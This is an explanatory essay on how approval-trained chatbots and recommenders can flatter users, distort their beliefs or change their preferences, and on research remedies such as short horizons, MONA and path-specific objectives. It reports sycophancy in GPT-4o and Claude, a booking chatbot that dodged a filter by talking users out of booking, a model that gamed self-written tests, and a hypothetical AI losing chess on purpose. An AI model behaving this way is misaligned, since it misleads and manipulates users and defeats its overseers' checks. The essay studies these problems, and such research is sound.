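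OpenAI mainly describes a chatbot telling people what they want to hear. Some users may have come away with false beliefs or acted rashly, but OpenAI's account includes no measurements of what they believed or wanted before and after using it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behavior on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company planned to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" instead, which is close to what the developers of Alice's assistant told it to maximize.

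### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The researchers defined people as *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone.

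Another Claude model rated each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. By Anthropic's figures, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the exact rates are less trustworthy than the differences between topics.

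Flattery and belief change were hard to separate in these conversations. When Claude might have distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by confirming what they already suspected. Some users believed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude's agreement seemed to encourage them to elaborate on the story. Anthropic stresses that users played an active part, asking for the verdicts and scripts that Claude supplied. A chatbot that confirms a suspicion on request is telling the user what they want to hear, but it may also make them more certain that the suspicion is true.

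Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and many had acted on them. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, users had done something that conflicted with their own values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying that it didn't sound like them. The researchers found no cases in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could detect a case only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, and a user who had come to share Claude's low opinion of her partner, for example, would see no reason to complain.

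The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users seemed to have already adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values.

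Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and didn't ask the same people twice, so their results don't show that people liked the advice and then regretted it. They also often used a user's regret to identify actions that conflicted with the user's values, which partly guarantees low ratings. The result for false beliefs is harder to explain this way, because most users who had adopted such beliefs still expressed them and went on rating the conversations favourably.

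Developers usually train on a *preference model*, which predicts how people will judge a reply, rather than on raw thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers, then selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. So this preference model didn't reproduce the bias in the raw ratings, but it did little to protect users either.

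### Measuring what people want

To show that a chatbot changes preferences, researchers have to ask people what they want before and after using it, and compare their answers with those of people who did something else. Several recent experiments come close to this. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human. It then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their answer, for a five-minute text chat. The AI, which was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another, had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic.

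People who talked with the AI became more willing to choose an AI in future, including those who had asked for a human. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. A conversation can therefore change whether someone wants an AI or a human next time, even if they don't rate the AI's support as better.

The participants' values may not have changed, though. Before the chat, they generally expected less emotional support from an AI than from a human, but also less judgement. Some may have learned in five minutes with the AI that it was more supportive than they had thought. Similarly, someone who tries an unfamiliar dish and orders it again has learned something about the dish, but may want the same things from a meal as before.

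Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked with an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Learning explains the move away from humans less easily than the move towards AI, since talking with an AI gives no direct information about human listeners. But people who have found a patient listener may rank everyone else lower. The study had no group that spent the month without an AI, so it can't show how far preferences would have moved anyway.

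*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured values more directly. In the experiment, 200 adults wrote advice about three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values each time. Before advising on the second dilemma, some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards "personal focus", meaning values that concern their own interests. Since the comparison group also read AI advice, the conversation itself probably caused the difference. But the shift was temporary, so it looks more like a passing state of mind than a new set of values.

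*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a more durable effect. Participants talked with a chatbot designed to persuade them, and the researchers measured changes in how immoral they thought certain acts were and how much punishment the acts deserved. Of these results, a lasting change in moral judgement is the closest to a change in what someone values. But a person might judge an act less harshly only because they have come to believe it does less harm.

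*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) separates facts from values more carefully. Its 336 participants gave their preferences on US defence spending. The chatbots all used the same accurate facts but framed them in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. A single conversation moved people's views in the intended direction when the framing matched their values, and tended to move them in the opposite direction when it didn't. Differences in the facts can't explain this, though people's views on defence spending are partly views about how to achieve other things they value, such as peace or low taxes. The result also suggests that flattery and persuasion can work together, since the chatbots moved people as intended when they repeated those people's values back to them.

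These experiments show that conversations with chatbots can shift what people say they want, sometimes briefly and sometimes perhaps for longer, but none of them compared a chatbot trained on user ratings with an otherwise identical one. Williams and colleagues showed that approval training can teach a chatbot to exploit whatever earns good ratings. Such training could plausibly also teach a chatbot to change users' preferences when doing so raises its ratings, but no one has yet demonstrated this with real people. The existing evidence on approval training shows flattery and, to a lesser extent, false beliefs.

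### When to ask

The ratings of Claude suggest that the moment of asking matters. Suppose a woman is angry with her sister. Her assistant can write a furious message for her to send, or ask what she hopes to achieve by sending one. With invented ratings out of 10:

| What the assistant does | Her rating at once | A week later, if she regrets the message | A week later, if the assistant has convinced her that her sister is an enemy |
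|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the message | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Asks questions | 6 | 7 | 7 |

If the user rates the assistant immediately, writing the message scores higher than not writing it. If she comes to regret the message, ratings collected a week later reverse that order, which is the best argument for asking later. But waiting doesn't help if the assistant has also convinced her that her sister is an enemy, because she will think the message was deserved. If that belief is false, someone could tell her the truth and ask again. If the assistant has instead changed how much she cares about her sister, there is no false belief to correct, and a later rating reflects only what she thinks after the change. Similarly, Bob would give his feed top marks after his conversion, however long the developer waited to ask.

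Asking her later also gives the assistant a stronger incentive to change her. If training rewards the rating she gives after a month, it rewards everything in that month that raised the rating, including any change in what she wants. OpenAI's plan to emphasize long-term satisfaction has this weakness, although it should reduce the kind of flattery that people soon see through. Williams and colleagues encountered instability in longer conversations, but this is only limited reassurance because they expected manipulation to become more effective as multi-step training methods improved.

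A developer could instead use later ratings only as a check and train on something else. If people's ratings fall after they have acted on a reply, the immediate ratings were probably misleading. If the ratings don't fall, the developer still can't tell whether the reply served people well or their preferences have changed. A developer who always releases the version that does best on the check also selects for high later ratings, but more slowly.

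## Training a system not to pursue influence

Collecting ratings later increases the reward a chatbot can get by changing its user. Some researchers have instead tried to train systems without ever rewarding them for this. They leave open whether Alice's old or new preferences should count, but hope the question will come up less often with such training.

The simplest approach is to train the system with a short horizon. A feed that maximizes only the reward from the next item isn't rewarded for what Bob enjoys later, so it seems to have no incentive to change his preferences. Some researchers recommended short horizons for this reason. Others described one-step systems that still had influence incentives, and in a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender, Minmin Chen suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing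 three effects of the horizon.

### What a longer horizon changes

A longer horizon lets a system discover new kinds of influence, in addition to all those it could discover with a shorter one. If it takes five conversations to talk Alice out of her diet, an assistant that trains on one conversation at a time can never carry out the whole plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan works.

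It also gives influence time to repay its cost. Under current-preference scoring, Bob's feed loses 100 on the first conspiracy item and gains 100 on each later one:

| Horizon | Feed shows conspiracy content at every step | Feed does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |

Converting Bob raises the feed's total score only if the feed plans over at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a simple class of cases. But a short horizon protects Bob only if he isn't already a conspiracy theorist. If he is, a feed that considers only the current step shows him another conspiracy item, because that scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100. This keeps him converted, when doing nothing would have let him return to his earlier views.

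Finally, a longer horizon can reveal costs that a short one hides. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which draws more engagement than ordinary news at first but leaves readers disillusioned with the feed. With invented numbers, a reader might score the two like this:

| Reader | Clickbait | News |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 10 | 8 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that clickbait makes the reader disillusioned at the next step and that a step of news restores their trust. A one-step feed shows clickbait to a trusting reader, because 10 is more than 8, and news to a disillusioned one. It therefore alternates between the two and averages 6.5 per step. A feed that plans two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 18, while clickbait followed by news earns 13. If it plans again at every step, it always chooses news and averages 8. If the run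 has a fixed last step, though, the best policy shows clickbait there, because the reader's disillusionment can't reduce any later reward.

The longer horizon, like later ratings, helps here only because the reader ends up dissatisfied. If clickbait instead made people like clickbait more, a system with a longer horizon would count their new taste as a benefit. Initial-preference scoring does worse than both of these methods in the clickbait case. A trusting reader scores clickbait at 10, so a feed that uses a fixed snapshot of that reader's preferences shows clickbait at every step, whatever its horizon.

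A real feed can influence people in several ways at once, and a horizon that discourages one may encourage another. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon to reduce clickbait, but they warn that the same change could let a recommender learn to make people addicted. They consider it an open question whether recommenders in use find such harmful long-run strategies.

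Neither short nor long planning horizons are necessarily safe, and a horizon that falls between two safe ones may not be safe either. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem at either and might wrongly conclude that 10 was safe too.

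### How a greedy system can come to plan ahead

Carroll and colleagues also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Retraining can give a system foresight its developers didn't intend. Suppose a video site trains a model to predict, for each video it could show next, how many minutes the user will watch during the rest of the session. The site shows the video with the highest prediction. The system doesn't search through plans or simulate the user's future, so an engineer might well describe it as greedy.

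But the prediction covers everything that follows the video, including how the site itself goes on to behave. If $\pi_k$ is the site's current policy, the model learns

$$Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) = \text{expected minutes until the session ends, if the site shows } a \text{ in situation } s \text{ and then follows } \pi_k$$

Choosing the video with the highest $Q^{\pi_k}$ gives a new policy, $\pi_{k+1}$. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, call this step *policy improvement*. The new policy does at least as well as the old one in every situation, because making a better first choice and then following the old policy can't do worse than following the old policy from the start. The same argument applies to each later choice. The site then records new sessions, retrains the model on them and again chooses the video with the highest estimated value. If there are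 finitely many situations and videos, repeating this eventually produces the policy with the most watch time over the whole session.

Bob's case shows that this can take only a few rounds. In this version, his scores at the time replace minutes, and a session lasts three steps. At first, the feed shows him no conspiracy content except in occasional random tests.

- In the first round, the model predicts a total of −190 if the feed shows unconverted Bob a conspiracy item at the start. He dislikes the item (−100), the old policy then gives him nothing when he wants more (−100), and he returns to normal (10). Doing nothing throughout earns 30. But the tests have also produced a few converted Bobs. At the second step, showing one of them another item leads to a total of 0 for the remaining steps, compared with −90 for stopping. The retrained feed therefore shows conspiracy content to converted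 Bob only.
- In the second round, a conspiracy item at the start leads to two more that Bob enjoys. The model now predicts −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats 30, and the feed converts him.

This argument holds only if the model can tell converted users from unconverted ones, the records include enough trials of every option, the predictions are accurate, and people react the same way from one round to the next. Real sites meet these conditions only roughly, so they may move towards the long-horizon policy without reaching it. The horizon also ends with the session, so this site gains nothing from changing what someone will watch next week unless its developers start predicting that week's viewing time as well. Repeated retraining doesn't lengthen the horizon of a model that predicts only how long someone will watch the next video.

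### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration that even a learner that counts only its present reward can end up acting for the future. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, as a recommender does when it changes its users. They call an incentive to cause this shift *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they wanted to know which changes to training would reveal it.

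In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner could give up half a point at any step to gain a full point at the next. A learner that counts only its present reward should always refuse, and ordinary one-step learners nearly always did. They then added *population-based training*, a common method in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to make the trade. Each still counted only its present reward, but those that had been making the trade tended to have higher rewards at selection time, so the method copied them.

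Selection wasn't the only cause, because a single learner also made the trade. It used Q-learning, a standard method, with a horizon of one step, and in three runs out of five it traded about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that has just given up half a point usually does so again, so the full point from the previous trade tends to arrive during the next one. The learner then attributes that point to the later trade instead of the earlier one.

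Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and those it served well came back more often. The researchers trained twenty recommenders in parallel to predict clicks, and selected among them for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. Greater accuracy may not fully explain this, because when the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, selection was still associated with more change above 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, it was associated with less change.

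To prevent this, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a learner that gave up immediate reward for a future gain would be in another copy when the gain arrived. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. We can't use their simulation to estimate how much selection affects real users, because they built the changes in readers' interests into it. But developers select in a similar way when they keep releasing whichever chatbot gets the best later ratings, even if they train each one on single replies.

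### Getting foresight from an overseer

A strictly one-step assistant wouldn't be much use to Alice, since helping her eat better means doing things now that pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, suggest a way to keep some foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system maximizes only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help later. The system can therefore learn to take steps toward a distant goal, but only steps whose value the overseer can recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when choosing an action, the system has an incentive to control the current reward and approval, but none to control later states and rewards.

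They tested the method on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. The model earned one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another if its program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that almost any program would pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. When the rewards were the same but the test-writing step got no credit for the program's later reward, the model earned less but wrote better programs. The self-written tests resemble Alice's preferences in that an early action sets the standard for judging a later one. But the experiment had only two steps and involved no people, so it doesn't show that a system trained this way would leave anyone's preferences alone.

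The source of the approval affected whether the method worked. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, and multi-step cheating returned. This suggests that the method would also fail if a developer used the video site's predictions as the approval term. Those predictions come from records of what happened after each video, so the supposedly myopic system would again be rewarded for changing its users.

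Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't understand. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they judged that the risks from those systems were still limited. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. They give flattery as an example, so the method wouldn't stop Alice's assistant from telling her that she has earned a treat. The assistant would also have an incentive to mislead the overseer about how a reply will turn out. The overseer still has to judge what "helping later" means for someone whose preferences may change, and if the overseer approves of soothing Alice, training will produce an assistant that soothes her.

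### Rewarding only some of the effects

Another approach keeps the long horizon but removes part of the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. For a news feed, a simple version is:

```
                 S: loyalty, bandwidth, etc.
               ↗                             ↘
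A: item shown                                  R: reward
               ↘                             ↗
                 Z: the user's preferences
```

An ordinary feed gets credit for every effect of its action $A$ on the reward $R$, so if it can raise the reward by changing the user's preferences $Z$, it has an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues call $Z$ *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say which values of $Z$ are good and that deliberately changing $Z$ can easily do harm. Their *path-specific objective* gives the feed credit only for effects that don't pass through $Z$.

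The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, such as doing nothing, and estimate how the user's preferences would develop after it. Call the result $Z_{\bar a}$.
2. For each action $a$ that the feed could take, work out what would happen to everything else, $S_a$.
3. Score the action as if both were true, using the expected value of $R(S_a, Z_{\bar a})$, and choose the action with the highest score.

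Suppose a feed can either show unconverted Bob three conspiracy items or do nothing, which is the default. An ordinary feed predicts that he will enjoy the second and third items, so its expected total for showing all three is 100. The path-specific feed scores all three by unconverted Bob's preferences, for a total of −300, so it does nothing and gets 30.

The same calculation removes the reason to prevent change. In the cooking game, the robot with a snapshot blocked a player from picking up an onion because the player would have come to like the job. A path-specific objective assumes that the player's taste for onions takes its default course whatever the robot does, so the robot gains nothing by blocking the player. Krueger and colleagues had already argued that removing an incentive to change people is often better than adding one to keep them the same, since people also change in response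 to good arguments.

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate how preferences would develop by default. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy that the developers trust. If they can't do that, they can use a rule for how such preferences usually develop, or assume that the preferences stay as they are now. This last option is close to the refreshed snapshot in initial-preference scoring. In all three cases, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, or the system will again have an incentive to influence preferences.

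Beyond a single step, developers generally can't find the score by experiment. They would need to observe what happens when the feed shows Bob an item but his preferences develop as though it hadn't. That combination never occurs in reality, so they need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. They also have to decide which variables to protect. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues protected preferences but let the feed build loyalty, reasoning that good service is a fair way to win it. However, the objective also rewards loyalty that develops because the feed has become addictive.

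### When influence is only a side effect

That experiment used the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific score when selecting which recommenders to copy. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the simulated policy doing slightly better, so the incentive had been causing some of the drift. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

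The simulated users' preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, since they showed the same topics more often. The main objection to the whole approach is that a system can have no incentive to change people's preferences and still change them a great deal.

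The path-specific feed can even keep Bob a conspiracy theorist for as long as he uses it. Suppose he is already one when the feed starts, and would return to his earlier views after one step if the feed did nothing. At the present step he is still a conspiracy theorist, so showing him another conspiracy item scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100. The scores are calculated as if he will return to his earlier views at the next step whatever the feed does. The feed therefore shows him the item, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and it makes the same calculation at the next step. It never gets credit for keeping him one, but the effect on Bob is the same as with a feed that does.

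Farquhar and colleagues reply that side effects are usually less dangerous than influence that a system has an incentive to produce. They compare some systems to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives random or rough handling. They call a state *stable* if actions that don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it, and they suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people form them under pressure from many directions. They say that their method makes a system safe only if the protected state is stable, and that their simulated users' preferences were not stable.

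The comparison with fumbling assumes that side effects are more or less random, but a recommender's aren't. Suppose it shows someone a thousand articles on ten topics. If it chooses at random, it shows about a hundred on each, and their effects on the person's interests largely offset one another. If it accurately picks the topic the person already likes best, nearly all thousand push those interests in the same direction. This push doesn't improve the feed's results, but the accuracy that causes it does. Farquhar and colleagues themselves describe a similar danger, in which the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalize them. Carroll and colleagues include side effects in their definition of an influence incentive because of cases like these.

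The reply is more convincing about what happens when developers try to stop the influence. If a feed gains from converting Bob, training can lead it to find another way when the developers block the first. Something similar happened with the booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. When a filter blocked its false claims, it turned to talking users out of booking. If the influence is only a side effect, training doesn't push the system to replace it. For example, if showing one topic too often narrows people's interests, the developers can add variety without training the system to narrow them by other means. But they have to notice the problem first, and the path-specific score won't reveal it because it leaves out what actually happens to people's preferences.

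Intention may also matter for blame. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal, so the path-specific feed doesn't intentionally keep Bob converted. Bob's beliefs are the same either way, and the lack of intention is a poor excuse for developers who have seen the drift in a simulation and release the feed anyway.

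## Scoring by the preferences people would have had without the AI

The path-specific feed scored its actions by the preferences Bob would have had if it had done nothing. Farquhar and colleagues used this default to remove the feed's incentive to change his preferences, but it can also be used to decide which preferences count. On this proposal, an AI should satisfy the preferences the person would have had without it. Unlike a snapshot from the first day, these can change over time, but the AI can't alter them as it can the person's current preferences.

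Carroll and colleagues express this as an objective. If $x_t$ again stands for what happens at step $t$, the best policy has the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{inaction}})\, R_\theta(x_t)$$

For each step, the AI estimates the probability that the person would have been in each condition $\theta$ at that time if the AI had always done nothing. It then averages the scores from the reward functions, using those probabilities as weights.

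Suppose Alice worries about her diet but, without the assistant, would have had a 90 per cent chance of relaxing about it within a year. Suppose also that she scores a burger at −10 and a salad at 5 when worried, and at 8 and 4 when relaxed. After a year the burger averages 6.2 and the salad 4.1, so the assistant orders the burger. Under initial-preference scoring it would always order salads. It still gains nothing by soothing her, because the 90 per cent is an estimate of what would have happened without it.

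If the chance were 70 per cent, the salad would win by 4.3 to 2.6, even though Alice would probably have preferred the burger. Worried Alice feels more strongly about the choice, and the average reflects this. So this objective, like current-preference scoring, assumes that a person's different selves measure in the same unit.

With this baseline, Bob also escapes lock-in. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when a ten-step run begins, then without the feed he would return to his earlier views after one step. The feed therefore shows him one conspiracy item, which scores 100, and then does nothing for the other nine steps, which score 10 each.

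### The strict version

No-AI baseline scoring changes how the AI evaluates its actions but doesn't stop it from influencing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective that forbids any such influence. Each way the person's preferences could develop must be as likely as it would be if the AI did nothing. The AI then chooses the policy that does best under current-preference scoring, among those that meet this condition. Current-preference scoring is dangerous when an AI can make people easier to please, but the constraint is supposed to prevent the AI from doing that.

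An assistant could still do a lot under this constraint if its work had no effect on what people want, such as finding Alice a cheaper flight. But the match has to be exact, so the constraint rules out suggesting a lentil recipe if that raises the chance that Alice takes up cooking by even one in a thousand. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, doing nothing is the only policy left. Even converted Bob gets no conspiracy item at the first step, because seeing one would delay his return to his earlier views.

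A designer could instead allow small differences, but would then have to decide how to measure them and how large a difference is acceptable. The constraint also does not distinguish between kinds of influence. It forbids a therapy chatbot from treating a client's fear of flying, even if the client asked for the treatment, just as it forbids a feed from converting Bob.

### When unaided change is a poor standard

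If someone's preferences wouldn't have changed without the AI, the no-AI baseline gives the same result as a snapshot. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet, so his assistant still pushes him into a life he comes to dislike. The strict version would leave him alone, because the push changes what he wants.

Preferences can also change for the worse without the AI. Imagine that Bob's closest friends are conspiracy theorists and would have converted him within a month. After that month, the feed scores its actions by his converted preferences and shows him conspiracy content at every step, although it isn't responsible for his conversion. The strict version wouldn't let the feed show him anything that might keep him from converting, even if it was accurate. Both objectives accept whatever would have happened without the AI, although friends, advertisers and bad luck also change people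 in ways they would object to.

The opposite problem is that an AI may fail to help someone change for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has energized her, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Without the trainer she would have stayed tired, so this method uses her tired scores, and the trainer leaves her alone.

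These numbers are the same as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy content". Any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't both keep conspiracy content from Bob and have the trainer nudge Diana. Perhaps the trainer shouldn't nudge her, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest. But if it should, the reason must be something the model leaves out.

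No-AI baseline scoring still gives credit for some improvements. If tired Diana already valued being fit, and valued it more than she disliked the nudges, the trainer would get credit for making her fit. But it can't get credit for an improvement that she would never have come to value without the trainer.

Scoring by these preferences can also cause lock-in when someone has changed for good reasons. Suppose the assistant shows Alice sound medical evidence that an occasional burger won't hurt her, and she stops worrying. If she would never have come across this evidence herself, the assistant will keep scoring burgers by the preferences she would have had if she were still worried, rather than the ones she has now.

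### What "without the AI" means

The baseline depends on what counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat news as the default, which they call somewhat arbitrary. Trusting readers preferred clickbait, while disillusioned readers preferred news. If the default had been clickbait, the results would have been nearly reversed:

| Default content | What readers would have been like | No-AI baseline scoring | Strict version |
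|---|---|---|---|
| News | Trusting throughout | Always shows clickbait | Always shows news |
| Clickbait | Disillusioned after the first item | Shows one clickbait item, then news | Shows clickbait until the last step |

If the default is news, the feed scores by the preferences of trusting readers however much clickbait it shows, so it never counts the damage the clickbait does. If the default is clickbait, it scores by the preferences of disillusioned readers, who want news. The strict version must leave readers as the default would have left them, so with a clickbait default it must keep them disillusioned. Neither objective helps a developer choose the default.

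Researchers who study *side effects*, the damage an AI does while carrying out some other task, had to choose a baseline too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an AI the reward for its task minus a penalty for how far the world had moved from a baseline:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the distance from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They tried three baselines in small simulated worlds.

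The simplest baseline is the state of the world at the start. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so an AI with this baseline could reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. It did so under both of the distance measures that account for how much an irreversible change matters. This baseline, applied to preferences, gives an assistant a reason to prevent changes it had no part in. If Alice's sister is about to talk her into relaxing her diet, the assistant might keep them from speaking. The cooking robot that blocked a player from picking up an onion had a similar reason.

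The second baseline is the state the world would have reached if the AI had done nothing from the start. This baseline solved the sushi problem but created another. In a second test, the AI earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the AI, so the intact vase was a departure from the baseline, and the AI could be penalized for it at every later step. Under most versions of the penalty, the AI collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. An assistant with a similar penalty might earn a reward for getting Alice through a twelve-week healthy eating course, during which she comes to love vegetables. Since she wouldn't have loved them without the assistant, it could then reduce its penalty by tempting her back to burgers.

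The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, takes everything the AI has already done as given and compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The AI is therefore penalized for each change only when it makes it, and has no reason to undo it later. To account for delayed effects, such as a remark that changes Alice's mind a month later, the AI also has to predict how things would go if it did nothing afterwards. In the tests, the AI avoided both interference and offsetting with this baseline.

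But a baseline that includes whatever the AI has already done does little to protect people from an AI that changes them. The assistant would be penalized at most once for soothing Alice, and only if the scoring included a penalty, and would then benefit from her new contentment for years. When Carroll and colleagues let a feed replan at every step, with the baseline starting from the present, the feed kept showing conspiracy content to Bob after he had been converted. The path-specific feed did the same, for the same reason.

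Doing nothing for one step can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road. If it does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same problem may arise when a lonely user has come to depend on a companion chatbot. If a sudden silence would make him despair, the chatbot is not penalized for anything else that causes him as much despair.

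Krakovna and colleagues mention another definition of inaction, from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, under which nobody ever turns the AI on. This avoids the sudden silence but raises the question of what would have taken the AI's place. Without her assistant, Alice might have asked her sister for advice or bought a rival company's assistant that soothed her just as much. In the second case, the no-AI baseline for her assistant would include the rival assistant's influence.

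### Making the baseline a fact to discover

In a blog post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong points out that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give people almost any values. He suggests defining human preferences counterfactually, so that an AI can't gain by altering them, but admits that it isn't clear how to do this.

He also considers a test for manipulation, in which designers rescale the AI's rewards so that a different set of human values becomes the easiest to satisfy. An AI that manipulates people would then push them towards the new set, while one that honestly learns their values would reach the same answer as before. But the test fails if the AI makes people agree with whatever it proposes. It would have a reason to do this under many different reward scales, so the outcome might look as stable as that of honest learning.

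*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the counterfactual idea for an AI that learns its reward function while acting to maximize it. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the parent says "banker", but becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if the parent says "doctor".

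If the child knows that her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. The child would ask her mother even if asking her lost her an extra point under both reward functions, because she would score 9 instead of 1. She would then score lower under both functions than if she had pursued the same career without asking.

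A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the interaction, the AI's policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with. In symbols,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, where $h$ is a complete record of the interaction and $e(h)$ is the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after $h$. The child's process is unriggable if each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, since she has an even chance of hearing "banker" whomever she asks.

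This condition is too weak. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it gets rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up with "white should win" as its goal, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the AI swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

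The strict version of the no-AI baseline has a similar gap, because it too compares only overall probabilities. Say that Bob, left alone, is equally likely to take up golf or fishing, depending on which of two neighbours he meets first. A feed with data on which one he met could always steer him to the hobby he would not have chosen. The constraint would allow this because the probability of each hobby would still be one half, even though the feed would have changed what Bob wanted in every case.

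Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on what the world is like, and the AI's actions can only help it find out. If $\mu$ stands for a way the world might be, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child's process has this property if she knows that her parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. Whichever parent she asks, she learns an answer that was already settled.

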